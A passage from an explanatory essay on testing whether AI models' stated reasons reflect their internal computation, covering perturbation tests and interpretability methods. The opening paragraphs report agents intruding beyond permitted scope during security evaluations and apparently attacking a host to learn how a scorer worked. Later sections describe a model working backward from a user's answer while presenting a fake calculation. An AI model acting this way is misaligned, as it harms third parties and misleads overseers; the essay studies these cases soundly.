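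A perturbation test could help to show whether the model sincerely believed the target was simulated or believed it because the task called for an intrusion. In a safe copy of the evaluation, a tester could gradually strengthen the evidence that the target is real. If the belief is sincere, the model should express it less often as the evidence grows, and should also intrude less often. The tester could then keep the evidence the same and make the task easy to finish without an intrusion. If the model now recognizes that the target is real, its earlier belief depended on needing the intrusion to finish the task.

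Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviors, including a misconfigured security exercise that can't be solved within the permitted scope. That exercise would be a good place to start with such edits, since a tester could compare it with a version that does have a permitted solution.

METR investigated a larger incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July 2026. In August, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

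The investigators based that conclusion on the record of what the agents wrote and did. Such a large record makes it less likely that they relied on a few odd remarks, but the 700 agents read each other's messages, so they don't provide 700 independent pieces of evidence. One agent's theory about the scorer could have spread to the rest. To check the claim about motive, a tester could rerun the evaluation in a sealed simulation and give the agents a full description of the scorer at the start. If the original agents attacked to find out how the scorer worked, most agents in the rerun should have no reason to attack.

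## Intervening inside the model

Two models can respond alike to every edit a tester tries and still compute their answers differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, which wraps around like a clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour dial. Some networks treated the numbers as angles on a circle and added the angles. Others learned a less intuitive procedure based on averaging the two numbers' positions, and some ran several procedures in parallel. Two such networks could answer every possible question correctly, so a tester couldn't tell from their answers which procedure either one used.

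*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) proves more generally that for any network whose signals loop back, there is a forward-only network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs at any chosen delay. In the paper's small example, recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave those odds after about four. But different mechanisms can also produce the same recordings when the recordings are incomplete.

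Block's lookup table raised the same problem in philosophy. Testers can try only some cases, and an internal difference between two refund agents may show which one is likely to fail on the others. A shop might not care about that difference if both agents would make the same decision in every case that could ever arise.

### Four tools

A language model processes text in layers. At each token, every layer updates a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the model computes the next token from the final layer's vector. Within each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens.

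A probe reads a property from these vectors. To build a simple one, a tester averages the vectors from runs in which the refund agent paid, then subtracts the average from runs in which it refused. The difference is a direction, w. If the vector from a new run points along w, the probe predicts a refund.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A person or another model then reads the text that activates each feature, such as text about broken goods, and labels the feature accordingly. The labels are interpretations, and the sum only approximates the original vector.

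Patching copies activations from one run into another and measures how far the output moves. Suppose the agent scores "refund" 3 units above "refuse" when the lamp is broken and 1 unit below it when the lamp is intact. These scores, called logits, are what the model turns into probabilities. The tester runs the intact version but replaces one head's output with its output from the broken version, and the difference rises from −1 to 2. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) gives a formula for the normalized effect:

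E = ( d_patched − d_altered ) / |d_original − d_altered|,

where d is the difference in logits. Taking the broken lamp as the original, E is (2 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.75, so this one head moves the output three quarters of the way. A value of 1 means that the patched run behaves like the original and 0 that it behaves like the altered version, but E can also fall outside that range.

Copying activations from the broken-lamp run into the intact-lamp run tests whether they are sufficient to produce the refund. Copying the other way tests whether they are necessary for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two directions are not symmetric. If two heads both carry the lamp's condition and either is enough to produce the refund, replacing one of them in the broken-lamp run does not remove the refund. Results can also depend on the measure. In tests on GPT-2 XL, *Towards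 Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that measuring probabilities instead of logits made one position in the prompt look more important.

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model writes, often one that a probe has found:

x′ = x + αw,

where x is the original vector and α sets the strength. As a control, the tester adds a random direction of the same length.

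A probe shows only that information is present. It could almost certainly read the customer's name from the refund agent's activations, since the name is in the prompt, but that wouldn't show that the name affected the decision. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) therefore treats probe results as predictive until an intervention on the same activations succeeds. The intervention may well fail. Jia and Mu found patterns that predicted whether a model would follow an inserted error, but steering with those patterns mostly failed.

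### Moral content and the word "morally"

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) used all four tools to study moral judgment. Suppose a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "wrong". A component that affects this answer could be responding to the moral content, to any request to judge someone's conduct, or to the word "morally". To distinguish these possibilities, the team wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words.

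| Kind of pair | Words in both versions | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | … a crying child at the playground | Comforting | Mocking |
| Prudence | … the tent before the first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting |
| Etiquette | … the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting | Avoiding |
| Descriptive | The harvest after a season of … | steady rain | severe drought |

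Other pairs concerned taste or the quality of evidence. Five annotators, who didn't know the intended categories, judged 242 pairs, and the team kept the 227 that most annotators labeled as intended. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 involved another norm and 40 were descriptive. Each phrase appeared in one prompt ending in "is morally" and another ending in "is". The 14 models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. Seven were base models, and the other seven were the same models after training to follow instructions.

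An earlier search shows why both the content and the word have to vary. In one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the team found 91 features that were much more active on moral prompts than on neutral ones. But the moral prompts all ended in "morally", while the neutral ones ended in phrases such as "is typically". The team then swapped the endings and measured the features' average activity again.

| | Ends in "morally" | Ends in a neutral word |
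|---|---|---|
| **Moral content** | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| **Neutral content** | 0.096 | 0.001 |

These features respond mostly to the word, a cue that usually accompanies moral content. The top right and bottom left cells show that removing the word cuts the features' activity by 95%, while removing the moral content cuts it by about a third. Comparing only the other two cells would suggest that these are moral features.

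The new pairs gave the same result in all 14 dictionaries the team tested, covering seven of the models. With "morally" at the end, the features were 70% to 99% as active on descriptive phrases, such as the one about the harvest, as on moral ones. Without the word, their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its earlier level. "Ethically" activated most of them nearly as strongly, but starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" had hardly any effect. The features seem to respond to a word at the position where the team measured them.

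Smaller sets of features did respond more strongly to moral content. The team selected these features by comparing moral pairs with pairs about other norms. All the pairs ended in "morally", so the word itself could not account for a difference between the two groups. In 11 dictionaries, the selected features were only 9% to 40% as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. This difference is partly a result of how the team selected the features, but it also appeared in new pairs that the team had not used in the search.

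The dictionaries are also a poor guide to what a model lacks, because a moral feature could exist in the model and be missing from the dictionary. When the prompts ended in "morally", 13 of the 14 dictionaries were worse, on average, at reconstructing the difference between the two versions of a pair than a dictionary that assumed no difference.

### What the attention heads add

Liga and colleagues based their causal claims on patching attention heads, which needs no dictionary. They ran the worse version of each pair, copied in one head's output from the better version, and measured how far the answer moved. Because some pairs produce larger effects in every head, they converted each head's effect, e, into a share of the total for that pair:

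share of head h = |e_h| / Σ |e|.

The average effect of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B was only 1.03 times as large on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms with the same ending and answer words. When moral pairs were compared with neutral pairs instead, the ratio was 2.25, and 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs. Without the comparison to other norms, these results might suggest that nearly the whole model is devoted to morality.

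In each model, the ten heads that the earlier search had identified as moral accounted for about the same share of the effect on new moral pairs as on new pairs about other norms. The ratio between the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. The heads evidently belong to a general mechanism for judging things good or bad, which also covers norms such as etiquette and workmanship.

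The models do use this mechanism. Removing the ten heads' output reduced the preference for the better version by about a fifth to a quarter. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, it removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. The effect was smaller when models had to choose between two labelled options, and it exceeded that of every random set in only about half of the models.

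These results also show that a probe can be misleading. A probe on the ten heads' output identified which of the five standards a pair involved in 83% of cases, but it did equally well on ten random heads. So information about the standard was present throughout the model, but it hardly affected how much the ten heads contributed. Interventions showed that it had a small effect elsewhere. In seven of the eight smaller models tested, removing the direction associated with moral words weakened moral judgments by 2% to 11% and other judgments less or not at all.

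The heads are better evidence that models track reasons than most of the features are. They work without the cue, and they draw on the words that make one version better than the other. However, many of these words, such as "comforting" and "mocking", are pleasant or unpleasant in themselves, and the heads may be responding partly to that. The study measured only how models complete short phrases, so it can't show what the heads do when a model gives advice or acts as an agent.

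### The vocabulary trap

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, listed the neurons that were most active when one model answered 54 moral prompts. Neurons are individual units in the network, and another AI system had written a description of each one. About 5% of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The most active ethics-related neuron typically ranked third by activity in 31 versions of the trolley problem, where someone can save five people by sacrificing one, and ninth in the other prompts.

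The rankings depend heavily on the labels. When the researchers stopped counting a single neuron as ethical, the typical rank in the trolley prompts dropped from third to sixth or seventh. A high rank may also reflect the model's answer, since the measurements pooled the prompt with the reply.

The study proposes what it calls the vocabulary-trap hypothesis. On this view, incidental words activate features associated with some subject, and these change the model's verdict or its reasons even though the moral content is the same. For example, the word "dilemma" appeared alongside groups of neurons concerned with games. But the neurons may only be registering the words in the prompt, or knowledge about games may be a proper part of reasoning about a strategic choice. Dasdan and colleagues say that three tests are still needed:

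- Run paraphrases with the same moral content many times, and check whether the wording reliably changes which features are active.
- Check whether the verdicts or the reasons for them change between the same paraphrases.
- Intervene on those features, with controls for general disruption, and check whether they cause the change.

The second test would detect a dependence on wording, as many of the behavioral studies did, but only the third could show that the suspected features are responsible. The audit used one response per prompt and no interventions, so the vocabulary trap is still a reasonable but unconfirmed guess.

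### Working backwards from an answer

Circuit tracing uses features to follow a computation from the prompt to the answer. Researchers draw a graph of which active features strengthen or weaken which others. They then test the graph by suppressing some features and checking whether later ones change as expected. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used this method to compare two pieces of written reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

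In one problem, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, so the written step matched the internal calculation. In the other, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't compute that cosine internally. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it, but the graph showed that it had worked backward from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5.

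A reader would have had trouble noticing this. If the number is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 looks like a rough but genuine calculation. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4" or for dividing by 5, the model's answer moved away from 0.8.

An ordinary perturbation test supported the same conclusion. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer in both problems, the model's reasoning always arrived at the suggested answer in the cosine problem and at the correct answer in the square root problem. This test alone would have shown that the suggestion influenced the cosine answer. The graph also showed that the suggestion did so by determining an intermediate step, which the model then presented as a calculation.

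The researchers already had a clear idea of what they might find, and they published cases in which the method worked. The graph also couldn't show why the model used the suggestion. These two examples show that backward reasoning happens and that tracing can sometimes detect it, but not how common it is.

### Answers available before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) combined behavioral and internal tests on a larger scale. They tested five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of yes-or-no questions. Replacing the chain of thought with three dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They then trained a probe to predict the final answer from the activations just before the reasoning began. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B, where random guessing would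 score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social conduct | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sports | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, as one would expect if the model works out those answers while writing. But a high score doesn't prove that the model had already decided. It may have represented a claim as implausible and then reasoned properly to that conclusion. On the sports questions, the probe scored 0.956, yet removing the reasoning changed 52% of Gemma's answers.

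Steering gives better evidence that the activations affect the answer. Adding the probe's direction while the model wrote its reasoning and answer often reversed the answer, more often than adding a random direction of the same length. In some cases the model invented facts to support the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others it wrote a correct argument and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Cox and colleagues note that some reversals may come from the direction's direct effect on the final answer, since they were still adding it when the model wrote that word. Stopping just before the answer would test this.

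*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) reports that probes can detect when a planted hint is driving a model's reasoning, both before and after the chain of thought, even when the text gives a different justification. The probe direction had little effect on the one reasoning model tested.

### Disturbing more than the target

An intervention can change an answer just by damaging the model. As Cox and colleagues steered more strongly, more of the replies became unreadable. Steering in random directions also changed answers, at rates that levelled off near 50%, as one would expect if the model were guessing between two options. A steering result therefore means little without random directions as a control. Even a precise edit can have side effects. Feng and colleagues suppressed neurons to stop mentions of testing, but those neurons also contributed directly to refusals.

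Model size also affects the results of these interventions. Chen, Plaat and van Stein copied features from runs with written reasoning into runs without it. This raised the probability of the right answer in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. In Cox and colleagues' study, the two largest models were less affected by random directions than the smaller ones, so the effect of the probe's direction was clearer. Results from small models may therefore understate or overstate what these methods can do in the largest ones.

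In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six leading models pairs of prompts, one plain and one that pressured the model, for example by telling it to keep its values out of its reasoning. The models differed in how they resisted. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe could predict the type of response with 87% accuracy before the model began to write. Adding the probe's direction raised the rate of one behavior from 0% to 86%, and removing it cut the behavior's natural rate by more than half. A random direction of the same length had no effect.

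Adding and removing the direction both worked, which is good evidence that the model uses it. These results don't show which feature of the prompt normally activates the direction, which someone asking about reasons would also want to know. Finding that out would require editing the prompt as well. Reading activations doesn't replace such edits, as Karvonen and colleagues found when three tools for reading activations failed to improve predictions of the edits' effects.

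Probing and steering also require access to a model's parameters. Jalal-Kamali lacked this access for four of the six models, so could not use either method on them. Outside researchers can test how those models behave, but must rely on the developers for any evidence from inside the models.
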